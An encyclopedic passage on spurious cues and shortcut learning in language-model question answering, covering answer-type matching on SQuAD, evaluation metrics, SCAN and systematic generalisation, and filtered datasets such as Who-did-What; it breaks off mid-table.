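# Spurious cues in language-model question answering, such as answering a who-question with any name from the text

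## Who-questions, passages and the shortcut of picking a name

In machine reading comprehension, a system answers questions about a given passage. Researchers have used such tests since the late 1990s to find out how well programs understand language. Most of the systems now tested are language models, which learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text. Many of the questions begin with "who", and the right answer is usually a person, so a model can get a fair share of them right by returning a name from the passage without working out what the question asks. A high score may therefore reflect this shortcut rather than reading, and much research has tried to distinguish the two.

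*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) lists four answer formats. The system may copy a stretch of words from the passage (extractive), compose its own answer (free-form), choose from a list of options, or fill in a missing word in a sentence. Most of what researchers know about shortcuts in question answering comes from the extractive format, and much of that from a single dataset.

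That dataset is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each of some 23,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and to highlight the shortest span of text that answered each one. This produced 107,785 questions on 536 articles. For example, one question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity", taken from a paragraph that includes the words "falls under gravity". People make up 12.9% of the answers, so a rule that only finds names could never do well on SQuAD as a whole. But the same trick works for dates, other numbers and places, which bring the share to about 37%.

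Extractive answers are easy to mark, and two scores are in general use. Exact match is the percentage of answers that equal a reference answer once punctuation and articles are gone. F1 gives credit for partial overlap. It combines precision, the share of the words in the system's answer that also occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that the answer covers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

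Rajpurkar and colleagues give the example of two answers, "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer one is the reference, precision is 1 because both words of the short answer occur in it. Recall is 0.5 because the short answer covers two of the four words that remain after dropping "the". F1 is then 0.67, while exact match is zero. Harmless disagreements like this are the main reason people scored only 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1.

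Models overtook people quickly. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best F1 rose from 67.75 in August 2016 to above the human level in September 2018, and reached 95.38 in 2020. (The human level here is 91.22, on version 1.1 of the dataset; the 86.8 belongs to version 1.0.)

Free-form answers are harder to mark. In one example from *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the reference answer to a question about the number of field goals in a game was "2", and a model wrote "Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made". A human marker accepted this answer, but exact match and F1 both scored it zero. Across 1,288 answers from eight models, the correlation with human judgement was only 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1, but 0.85 for a second language model acting as marker. That model's agreement with people was 0.86 for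 names but only 0.35 for job titles. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) also favours using a language model to compare each free-form answer with a reference. It reports that scores on some multiple-choice tests that appear saturated drop considerably when models have to produce the answer themselves.

All these methods mark the answer alone. Two models that return "Priya" get the same credit, whatever led each of them to the name.

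### One passage in two versions

Suppose a passage reads, "A librarian lent a book to a student, who gave it to Priya," and the question is "Who ended up with the book?" Priya is the only person named, so the rule "return a person's name" gives the right answer. The rule ignores the rest of the question, so it would also return Priya for "Who lent the book?", when the correct answer is the librarian.

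If everyone in the passage has a name, as in "Maria lent a book to Tom, who gave it to Priya," the answer to the original question is still Priya, but the rule now fits three names and provides no way to choose among them. A random pick would be right one time in three.

Some real test passages contain only one possible answer of the type the question asks for, while others contain several. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, show a SQuAD passage about the hacking of Sony Pictures in which "November 2014" is the only expression of time, so the word "when" is enough to identify the answer. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) describes matched pairs made from SQuAD. In one pair, deleting the sentence about a rival name, Lisa, leaves Beyoncé as the only person to choose from.

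Take a test of 100 passages, of which 60 name one person and 40 name three. The rule gets all 60 of the first group and can expect a third of the other 40:

60 × 1 + 40 × 1/3 ≈ 73

Luck typically moves this score by about three points either way. If all 100 passages name three people, the expected score is 100 × 1/3, or about 33. A model that reads the passages but gets 27 in every 100 questions wrong for reasons unrelated to the number of names, such as unfamiliar words, would still score about 73.

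| | One-name passages (60) | Three-name passages (40) | Mixed test, total | Test with three names throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule "return a person" | 60 right | about 13 right | 73 | 33 |
| Model that reads | about 44 right | about 29 right | 73 | 73 |

The two both average 73 on the mixed test, so nobody could tell them apart from that score alone. A larger test with the same mixture would not help, because the expected averages would stay the same. Breaking the scores down by number of names would distinguish them, as would a test on which the rule gives no help.

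A model may also read some passages and guess on others. Suppose it always finds the lone name, reads a share *r* of the three-name passages properly, and guesses on the rest. Its mixed score is then 60 + 40 × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/3). A score of 90 requires an *r* of only 0.625. A model could therefore score 90 while guessing on three-eighths of the three-name passages, the only ones where guessing can be detected.

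The table assumes that extra names don't make a passage harder to read, but in real text they can. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik et al., 2023) accounts for this by measuring how much human answers also differ between the easy and hard groups, and treats a gap of that size as ordinary difficulty.

### Cues, shortcuts and shifts

A *spurious cue* is a feature of the input that predicts the right answer in the available data but does not determine it in the task as a whole. Being a person's name is such a feature in the 60 passages that contain only one name. The version with Maria and Tom shows that the feature is spurious, because under Mikula and colleagues' definition one valid item that contradicts it is enough.

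A *shortcut* is a rule for answering that relies on a spurious cue instead of the intended reading or reasoning. Answering a "who" question with any person in the text, or a "when" question with any date, is a shortcut called *answer-type matching*, known since a 2017 paper by Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe. Ho and colleagues, in the 2022 survey, use "shortcut" for the correlation in the data, whereas Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use it for the decision rule. Using it for the rule is better, because a dataset can contain a cue that a given model never uses.

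To illustrate the difficulty, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell images of stars from images of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but when location no longer predicted the shape, it did no better than random guessing. Shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would each have been enough to sort the original images correctly, so no test drawn from the same source could have shown which of these the network was using.

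An *anti-shortcut example* is an item on which a given shortcut does not yield the right answer. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) define this precisely for answer-type matching in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* Software labels the names, dates and places in the passage, and an item counts as anti-shortcut if two or more of them have the same type as the answer. A model that only matches types will still get some of these items right by luck, so its score should be compared with chance, which is one half for two candidates and one third for three. An item is also anti-shortcut only with respect to a particular rule; for example, "return the last person named" correctly gives Priya in both versions of the passage.

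*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is tested on. Test items from the same source as the training data are *in-distribution*, and items from a different source are *out-of-distribution*. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, give the example of one test set made from Wikipedia articles and another from Amazon product reviews. Moving from the mixed test above to the one with three names throughout is also a shift, and a more informative one, because reviews that mostly mention one person would not change the rule's score.

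### Other common cues

Answer-type matching seldom works alone. Four other cues recur in the literature on SQuAD:

- Word overlap: in 76.3% of the SQuAD questions that Sugawara and colleagues examined, the answer lies in the sentence that shares the most words with the question.
- Nearness to question words: models tend to return a phrase that stands close to words from the question, a habit that Mikula and colleagues trace to work by Jia and Liang in 2017.
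- Position in the passage: Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, found about a third of SQuAD's training answers in the first sentence, and a model that they trained on those alone scored an F1 of 85.8 on first-sentence answers and 12.1 on the rest.
- Answer length: SQuAD answers average 2.6 words in the count by Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, and models trained on SQuAD go wrong more often when the answer is long.

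Bartolo and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write questions that a model would get wrong, and kept only the questions it did get wrong. With the strongest of their three models, the average answer grew to 3.2 words, and the longest run of words shared by question and passage shrank from 3.0 to 2.0. Names, dates and numbers also became rarer as answers, which the researchers attributed to how well models had learned to match answer types. Both these crowdworkers and SQuAD's were told to avoid the passage's own words, so the instructions alone are unlikely to explain the fall in overlap.

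Cues can also act together. The survey by Ho, Meissner and colleagues describes a test item with a passage in which Aaron is an editor and Mark is an actor. Asked which person is not an actor, the model answered "Mark". Both names fit a who-question, but "Mark" is closer to the word "actor" in the passage. These cues could explain the error, although a single item cannot rule out other explanations, such as a general weakness with negation.

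### Fine-tuned models and prompted models

The evidence covers two ways of getting a language model to answer questions. In *fine-tuning*, researchers take a model already trained on general text and train it further on examples of one task. For extractive question answering, they usually add an output layer that gives each word in the passage a probability of starting the answer and another of ending it. Many of the studies use BERT, a Google model from 2018, or its relative RoBERTa in this form. Such a model can only pick out stretches of text, and if all its question-answering examples come from SQuAD, any cue that helps it find answers in SQuAD is reinforced throughout fine-tuning.

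Models of this kind are old but still in use. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) note that SQuAD remains the default training set for most of the popular question-answering models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The models they studied had more than 2.4 million combined monthly downloads in April 2025.

A general language model needs no such training. The user puts the passage and the question into a *prompt*, and the model writes a continuation. This is called *zero-shot* use if the prompt contains no worked examples, and *in-context learning* if it contains a few. In-context learning doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) examines whether shortcuts can still arise when the model can pick them up for the task only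 from the examples in the prompt.

There is some evidence that prompting reduces the problem. Awadalla and colleagues compared over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets, and found that prompted models lost less performance under distribution shift than models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, object that earlier comparisons had set small fine-tuned models against large prompted ones. When they used the same models for both methods, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the two generalised about equally well. These findings are compatible, because Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned on only a handful of examples, and Awadalla and colleagues also saw robustness fall as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024. Training on many examples from one dataset may harm robustness more than fine-tuning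 itself does.

The two kinds of model also overlap. Mikula and colleagues tested two prompted models, T0 and Flan-T5, and SQuAD was among the more than 1,800 tasks on which Flan-T5 had been trained. General models can also pick up cues that have nothing to do with a passage. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model OLMo-2 on facts from Wikipedia, giving each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. They report that a model answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?" On average, though, the instruction-tuned models gave the original answer only 13 to 24% of the time when the pattern was filled with random words. The models still gave it 90 to 93% of the time when the researchers swapped key words for their opposites. When a fact was put into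 the pattern of a different kind of fact, accuracy fell from over 90% to between 40 and 51%. Shaib and colleagues deliberately built the link between pattern and subject into the training data, so these figures measure how readily a general model learns such a cue once it is there.

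## Why a shortcut counts against systematic generalisation

A model that answers "who" with any person in the text will get some questions wrong. More seriously, researchers suspect that it has not learned how the people in a passage relate to one another, and so lacks *systematic generalisation*, the ability to apply what one has learned about parts and relations to new combinations of them. Someone who has learned what "lend" means from a story in which Maria lends Tom a book can follow a story in which Tom lends one to Maria. Whether a shortcut is evidence against this ability depends on what the ability involves and how it is tested.

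### "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John"

The idea of systematic generalisation comes from a dispute about the human mind. In the 1980s many psychologists modelled thought with neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, objected that these models did not explain why anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They called linguistic ability *systematic* because the ability to understand some sentences goes together with the ability to understand certain others.

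Someone who had learned a language by memorising an enormous phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry can be learned without the others. Ordinary speakers are not like this, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation is that sentences have parts. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and "loves" takes a noun phrase on either side, then anyone who knows the pattern can form four sentences, including the two in which someone loves themselves.

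Networks learn from statistical regularities, and nothing in that process forces them to represent the parts of a thought as parts. Labelling the parts does not solve the problem. Suppose a system stores the thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally as a set of features: John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient. The same set fits the thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary, because nothing in it links Mary to "loves" rather than "hates". Answer-type matching keeps even less information. It reduces the passage to "person, person, person, person", and no rule can recover who loves whom from that list.

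Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks as such do not explain why minds are systematic. They did not rule out a network that behaves systematically, and they granted that one could build a symbolic system out of a network. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the difference between producing systematic behaviour and explaining it with a language of four sentences. A list of the four would produce perfect behaviour, but it would not explain why every speaker has all four and not, say, three. In question answering, the issue is usually the more modest, behavioural one of whether the model copes with new combinations.

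### SCAN and its successors

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned that into an experiment. Their dataset, SCAN, consists of 20,910 commands in a simplified English of only 13 words, each paired with its one correct sequence of actions. "Jump thrice" becomes three jumps, and "jump left" becomes a left turn and a jump. A learner who works out what words like "twice", "left" and "and" do can carry out any command. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, the usual design for language before transformers, and varied which commands they held back for testing.

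| Commands held back for the test | Best network in each test | Same design throughout |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| All longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| All commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| All longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% | 0.08% |

In the "jump" test, the networks saw "jump" alone many times, and they saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command. That would be enough for a person to carry out "jump twice". The networks did much better with "turn left", apparently because they had already seen the action of turning left in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left". Even then, a typical network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left". Adding examples of "jump" in longer commands helped only gradually. Accuracy on the rest was 38.3%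 after eight such examples and 88.4% after 32, more examples than a learner that had found the rule would need.

The test soon drew criticism, some of it from Lake and Baroni themselves. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily measure strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) describes new versions that combine familiar words in new ways, such as "jump around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), networks did considerably better on these, though still not well enough to suggest that they had learned the rules. Later datasets are closer to ordinary language use. In one of them, gSCAN, the meaning of a command depends on a visual scene (*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, 2026).

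Lake and Baroni later made the best-known case that neural networks can generalise systematically. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a small transformer on 100,000 miniature languages, each with its own randomly generated rules. For each one, the network received up to 14 worked examples and had to answer new queries. They then froze its parameters and tested it on a language it had not seen. Twenty-five people who did the same task gave the rule-following answer 80.7% of the time, and the best run of the network reached 100%. On SCAN's "jump" test, a version of the method had an error rate of 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for a similar network trained without it. That version still got every item wrong in SCAN's test of longer action sequences, and Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new language resembles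 the training languages.

Two replies address how close the resemblance must be. Goodale and Mascarenhas took the network that Lake and Baroni had reported as perfectly systematic and gave it 100 new strings in the language used for the human test, where the answers are rows of coloured discs. They tested each string with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 of the strings right under every assignment and 25 under none. On one string they examined closely, it succeeded 41% of the time when yellow was the new colour and 76% when red was. Some of the errors on that string are open to dispute, because about a fifth of the answers fit another way of grouping the words, but 14% fit no grouping. The network could learn a word for repeating a disc any number of times from two to eight, the range it had practised, but not a word meaning "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once",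 which only requires leaving the disc as it is.

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, retrained the network from scratch and got 95.2% on the original benchmark. But they found that 178 of the benchmark's 200 test languages used a combination of rule forms that had already appeared in training. When they varied the queries, accuracy fell from 98.4% for two-word inputs to 64.5% for eight-word inputs, even though eight words was within the range of lengths used in training. The 2023 method therefore teaches a network to use new words in familiar kinds of rule, which ordinary training had failed to do, but it falls well short of teaching rules in general.

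Tests such as SCAN may also be too easy, because each command spells out the actions it calls for. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, had transformers find a series of moves that turns one board of digits into another. Their largest model solved 79.6% of ordinary held-out boards, but only 55.3% of a set in which the moves often cancelled or hid each other's effects, and 15.8% of the hardest third. When they supplied all the moves except the last, the success rate rose to about the same level as on ordinary boards.

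Results for general language models are less consistent. GPT-4 scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's miniature languages in 2023. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) studies agents that operate web pages assembled from familiar modules. As the number of modules rose from three to eight, success fell from 85% to 19% for Qwen3-8B and from 97% to 46% for GPT-4o-mini. Each added module is another chance for error, but if the errors were independent, success at eight modules would be about 65% and 92%. The paper's method, which learns simple environments at test time, raised the rates at eight modules to 61% and 88%, recovering much of the loss. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) lists a related finding, that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". That finding concerns facts a model has to recall from training, whereas a reading test supplies the fact in the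 passage. All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so we cannot tell from their scores how the strongest current systems would do.

### When a feature is spurious

SCAN's random split shows how a network can pass one test without the rules it needs for another. Mikula and colleagues give a definition that makes this precise for question answering. Let *T* be the task, and let a valid pair (*x*, *y*) be an input, here a passage with a question, together with its right answer. A model learns features, which one can think of as rules *F* that lead from inputs to answers. Then:

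*F* is spurious for *T* if *F*(*x*) ≠ *y* for at least one valid pair (*x*, *y*) of *T*.

A feature that is not spurious must agree with every valid pair, including those in the training data and those in any shifted dataset. A feature that disagrees with a shifted dataset is therefore spurious, but one that agrees with it may be spurious too, because the two datasets together contain only some of the valid pairs.

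The rule "return the last person named" correctly answers "Who ended up with the book?" when a story names the final owner last. If every training story does this, and so does every story in a second dataset on a different subject by different writers, the rule fits both datasets perfectly. It is still spurious, because it gives the wrong answer for passages such as "Priya got the book from Tom, who had borrowed it from Maria", where it returns Maria instead of Priya. Real datasets can also share spurious cues. Mikula and colleagues found that models trained on other question-answering datasets often relied on the same cues as models trained on SQuAD.

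A test score measures a whole model, while the definition applies to individual rules. A model that had learned only sound rules could still lose points on a shifted dataset because of unfamiliar vocabulary, so a drop in score does not prove that any of its features is spurious. That proof requires a valid item for which the feature predicts the wrong answer. Attributing the feature to the model also requires evidence that the model uses it.

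### The argument in four steps

The case against a model that matches answer types runs as follows:

1. Many different rules fit the data a model learns from, and answer-type matching fits a large part of it.
2. Answer-type matching takes no account of who did what to whom.
3. It must therefore fail when two people swap roles.
4. A model that relies on it has therefore not learned the relation between them.

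It is hard to deny that many rules fit the data, but this doesn't establish which of them a given model has learned. Researchers still have to show that the model took the shortcut.

Type matching ignores roles by definition, but models seldom use it alone. *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein, 2022) discusses a SQuAD question about where the author of *Thoughts on Machiavelli* was born. The passage mentions Germany and the United States, and a model could pick Germany because it is the place nearest to the word "born". Nearness often correlates with the real relation between words, so a model that combines it with type matching has some information about roles, if only by accident.

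The claim about swapped roles is too strong, because type matching can still give the right answers after a swap, by luck or with help from another cue. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes the sentences "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer". Suppose the question for each is "Who came to the rescue?" Always answering "the lawyer" gets one of the two right, and choosing at random gets both right a quarter of the time. But the rule "return the first person mentioned" gets both right without any information about saving. It fails only in the passive, as in "The author was saved by the lawyer". Over the two active sentences and their passive versions, each of these fixed rules gets two out of four right, and choosing at random gets all four right one time in sixteen. A test therefore has to vary the wording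 enough to remove the help from other cues.

If a model answered every who-question by type matching, it would give the same answers whether or not it could tell a rescuer from the person rescued, so its score would be no evidence that it could. The stronger conclusion, that the model has not learned the relation, requires it to fail on questions where the shortcut doesn't help, even though it has everything else it needs to answer them.

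### Objections

"Who" is a real clue to the answer, and people use it too. A reader with a who-question can skip the dates and prices, and Ray Choudhury and colleagues note that people often skim on purpose to save effort. It would be odd to fault a model for doing the same. The problem arises when a model narrows the candidates to Maria, Tom and Priya but ignores the verbs, which it needs to choose among them.

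The clue can also mislead. The answer to "Who won the World Cup in 2002?" is Brazil, a country. Given a passage in which Brazil beats Germany 2–0 with two goals by Ronaldo, type matching would return Ronaldo. This one question makes "the answer to 'who' is a person" spurious under Mikula and colleagues' definition, however often that rule holds. A spurious feature can still be useful. A good reader first assumes that "who" means a person and drops that assumption when the rest of the question calls for a team.

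A more serious objection is that a model may have both the shortcut and the skill. Denning and colleagues found something like this in four language models with at most 8 billion parameters. They took 94 sentences like the one about the lawyer, swapped the roles in some versions and changed active to passive in others, and compared the activity each version produced in the models. The patterns of activity reflected a sentence's grammar but not whether the roles were the same or reversed, whereas people's ratings of how similar the sentences were did reflect the roles. Yet some attention heads, the components that pass information between words, tracked who acted on whom, whatever the grammar. The models could extract the roles, but this information only weakly influenced how they represented the sentence. The study measured internal activity and didn't test the models' answers, so it doesn't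 show how often they would name the wrong person.

A model like this has some grasp of the relation. Its behaviour can still be called unsystematic if it applies the skill to some sentences but not to others of the same form. This behaviour is also what matters to a user who receives the wrong name.

Another objection draws on the distinction between *competence*, what someone knows, and *performance*, what they manage on a particular occasion, which Fodor and Pylyshyn use themselves. People get lost in "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although it follows the rules of English, and they often do better with language when they have more time or a pencil and paper. Models deserve the same allowance. In SCAN's test of longer sequences, the networks tended to stop too early, and when Lake and Baroni forced the outputs to the right length, the best accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.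 *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) argues more generally that many failures to combine familiar things reflect unfamiliar material or too little room for reasoning, and that the capacity may still be there. It proposes testing this by keeping the rule fixed, varying how familiar the material is, and checking whether the failure persists when the material is thoroughly familiar.

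Some failures do persist. The transformer that Willkomm and colleagues tested could reproduce at least 99% of the worked examples it was given, and it answered both parts of a two-rule chain correctly, but it failed when it had to combine them. Goodale and Mascarenhas's network never got 25 of the strings right, which is also hard to explain as slips, since slips should be intermittent. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect that people would do much better, which is plausible, but people have not taken these particular tests.

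### What a test must show

To conclude from a shortcut that a model does not generalise systematically, researchers need a test that establishes all of the following:

- The model knows the parts. It can recognise the people, handle the verb in other sentences and answer the same question when there is no competition.
- The combination is new to the model. In SCAN the researchers control this completely. With a model trained on much of the web they can rarely be certain, and invented names help only in part, because the sentence pattern may still be familiar.
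- The shortcut and the correct reading lead to different answers. The same must hold for neighbouring shortcuts, such as taking the first person mentioned or the one nearest to the verb.
- The errors are the ones the shortcut predicts. If the model relies on type matching, it should name the wrong person, and not a date or a place. A general fall in accuracy could have many causes.
- The failure recurs across different names and wordings, remains when the model has more room to reason, and is larger than the difference people show on the same items.

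Concluding that a model *does* have the ability takes more evidence. Ray Choudhury and colleagues propose that a system has human-level competence at a task if it gets the answers right, relies mainly on information that a competent person would find relevant, and continues to do so under shifts that such a person would handle easily. Willkomm and colleagues are stricter. They rank benchmark scores as the weakest evidence, tests that vary the structure of the items as stronger, and the recovery of explicit rules from the model's internal computations as the strongest. In their view, the first two can show that a model does not apply a rule systematically, but only the third could show that it does. They carried out only the first two, so even a perfect score from their network would not have shown that it applied a rule systematically.

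## How far simple rules get on reading tests

Researchers can measure how much a reading test rewards a shortcut by writing the shortcut as a program and scoring it on the test. On SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues got an F1 of 4.3 by picking phrases at random, and 20.0 with a program that looks for a phrase surrounded by words from the question and ignores what kind of phrase it is. Rules that also use the answer's type score higher, though how much higher depends heavily on how researchers build them.

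### The right type, near the question's words

In *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) proposed *context/type matching*, a rule that looks for an answer that is of the expected type and close to important words from the question.

One example is the question "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage mentions building work on many palaces and churches, then lists some of the best examples: Krasinski Palace (1677–1683), Wilanow Palace (1677–1696) and St. Kazimierz Church (1688–1692). A reader has to connect the sentences to see that these are building dates. A simple rule can find the answer without making that connection. "When" calls for a time, which leaves three candidates, and the rule picks 1688–1692 because it is next to the church's name.

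To test how far simple rules can get, Weissenborn and colleagues built a model that can do little more than apply them. It gives two scores to every run of up to ten words in the passage.

The type score measures how well a candidate fits the kind of answer the question calls for. The model takes the question word, such as "who" or "how many", or the noun phrase after "what" or "which", as in "what year". It converts this into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. It does the same for the candidate and the five words on either side of it, since "president" just before a candidate suggests a person. A small neural network then computes the score from these numbers.

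The context score measures how many of the question's words appear near the candidate answer. Each word in the passage gets two values. The first is 1 if the word also occurs in the question and 0 if it doesn't. The second is graded, so that related words count too, and a question word counts for more if it is rare in the passage. The model averages each value over the nearest 5, 10 and 20 words on each side of the candidate. The score is a weighted sum of these 12 averages (2 values × 3 window sizes × 2 sides), with weights learned in training.

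For a candidate that starts at word *s* and ends at word *e*, the total is simply the sum:

*g*(*s*, *e*) = *g*<sub>type</sub>(*s*, *e*) + *g*<sub>context</sub>(*s*, *e*)

The model chooses the candidate with the highest total as its answer. It averages over the surrounding words, so it ignores their order within each window and uses almost no grammatical information. It still scored an F1 of 56.2 on SQuAD's development set, the questions that researchers use to check a model while they are building it. Rajpurkar and colleagues' own best model, which had 180 million features, many of them grammatical, scored 51.0. On NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN news stories, the simple model scored only 36.6.

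### FastQA

Weissenborn and colleagues then replaced the averages with a recurrent network, which processes the words in order, and called the result FastQA. They kept the two values that mark question words in the passage but left out the elaborate word-by-word comparison of question and passage that most research at the time focused on. On SQuAD's test set, FastQA scored an F1 of 77.1. The best single models on the official leaderboard in late December 2016 were r-net, with 77.9, and BiDAF, with 77.3. Adding a comparison component to FastQA raised its score to 78.9.

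Much of that performance came from marking the question's words in the passage. Without the marks, a version of the network scored 58.2 on the development set, barely more than the bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. Adding only the yes-or-no mark raised the score to 71.8. Weissenborn and colleagues suggest that a network that processes the passage without knowing the question has to keep track of everything anyone might ask about, and that the marks let it focus on what is relevant. Part of the gain may therefore come from better use of memory rather than from the answer's nearness to the question's words.

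Weissenborn and colleagues also checked some of FastQA's answers by hand. Simply applying the rule would have produced 35 of the 55 errors and 44 of the 50 correct answers they examined. One error came on a question asking for the date of the record low temperature in Fresno. The passage gave dates for both the record high and the record low, and both appeared among words from the question, so both fit the rule. The researchers concluded that FastQA, and probably other models with similar scores, had mostly learned the rule.

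The correct answers are weak evidence that the model follows the rule, because a careful reader would have given the same answers. The errors are better evidence, but a model that used the grammar but analyzed it incorrectly would also often choose a nearby phrase of the right type, and the analysis doesn't estimate how often. Extending the conclusion to other models is even harder to justify, because it rests mainly on their similar scores.

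### Rules written by hand

The bag-of-words model learned what a good answer looks like by training on tens of thousands of SQuAD questions. Hand-written rules do much worse.

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, mainly tested how models handle corrupted inputs, but they also scored two simple rules. One returns the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when", the first place for "where", and the first organisation, event or work of art for "what". It scored an F1 of 30.0 on SQuAD, against 75.6 for a fine-tuned BERT. The other rule returns the first person in the passage for every question and scored 26.7.

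That 26.7 is surprisingly high, given that people make up only 12.9% of the answers in the original SQuAD. This is probably because Sen and Saffari used version 2.0, which adds about 50,000 questions with no answer in the passage. If a passage contains no person's name, the rule returns nothing, which is correct when the question is unanswerable. So neither score is a clean measure of type matching. The question-word rule scored 35.9 on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches with passages averaging 96 words, but only 11.3 on NewsQA, whose passages average 709 words. Passage length cannot fully explain the gap, because the rule scored 25.2 on TriviaQA, whose passages are just as long as NewsQA's.

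Ray Choudhury and colleagues tried a rule that selects the sentence sharing the most words with the question, then returns a phrase of the right type from that sentence. They trained a separate model to predict the type, and it was right 85.7% of the time. The rule scored 26.7 on SQuAD, by coincidence the same as Sen and Saffari's person rule. It scored 21.6 when it used the first sentence of the passage instead of the best-matching one.

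They also applied the rule to *Quoref* (2019), a dataset whose questions require the reader to work out who or what an expression refers to. The rule scored 21.5 with the best-matching sentence and 12.3 with the first sentence, while people score 93.4. An example from Ray Choudhury and colleagues shows why such questions are hard for the rule. The text is "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the US. He was born in Hawaii," and the question is "Who was born in Hawaii?" The second sentence shares the most words with the question but contains no person's name.

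| What the program uses | F1 on SQuAD |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random phrase) | 4.3 |
| Overlap with the question, ignoring type | 20.0 |
| Type, in the first sentence | 21.6 |
| Type, in the sentence with most overlap | 26.7 |
| Type by question word, first match in the passage (version 2.0) | 30.0 |
| Type and nearness, learned from SQuAD (bag of words) | 56.2 |
| FastQA | 77.1 |
| People | 86.8 |

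The table doesn't show that nearness accounts for the whole jump from about 27 to 56. Ray Choudhury and colleagues' rule also uses word overlap, and gains only about five points from it on SQuAD. Two other differences probably matter more. First, the handwritten rules look for names, dates and the like, whereas 47.6% of SQuAD's answers are ordinary phrases such as "property damage", which the bag-of-words model can learn to recognise. Second, the bag-of-words model measures nearness phrase by phrase, which helps it find the exact answer. That is harder than choosing the right sentence. Rajpurkar and colleagues' model picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time but the exact answer only 40% of the time.

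Answer type alone is enough to answer only a minority of questions. Sugawara and colleagues checked 60 SQuAD questions by hand and found that only ten had a single candidate answer. Combining type with the question's words answers far more. When they set aside every question that a model could at least partly answer from its first two words, and every question whose answer lay in the best-matching sentence, 15.7% remained. A test designer who tried only a type rule on SQuAD would therefore conclude that shortcuts fail on most of its questions.

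### Who-did-What

If a simple rule does well on a test, test designers can remove questions until it no longer does. Onishi, Wang and colleagues (2016) used this method in *Who did What*, a dataset of more than 200,000 questions about people in the news. Each question is the opening sentence of an article with one person's name blanked out. The passage is a different article about the same events, and the options are two to five people named in that passage.

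In one example, the Tottenham manager hints that he will let someone leave "if the Bulgaria striker makes it clear he is unhappy". The options are Robbie Keane and Dimitar Berbatov. Keane appears first in the passage, but Berbatov admits that talk of a move has affected his performances. Both options are people, so answer-type matching does not rule either out.

Picking the first person named, however, gave the right answer 60% of the time, and picking the most-mentioned person 61%, compared with 32% by chance. Onishi and colleagues also tried two rules based only on how common a name is in news text, not on the passage. They grouped the questions by which of the four rules solved them and kept a share of each group. They chose the shares to keep as many questions as possible while holding every rule's accuracy to about chance.

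| Rule | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
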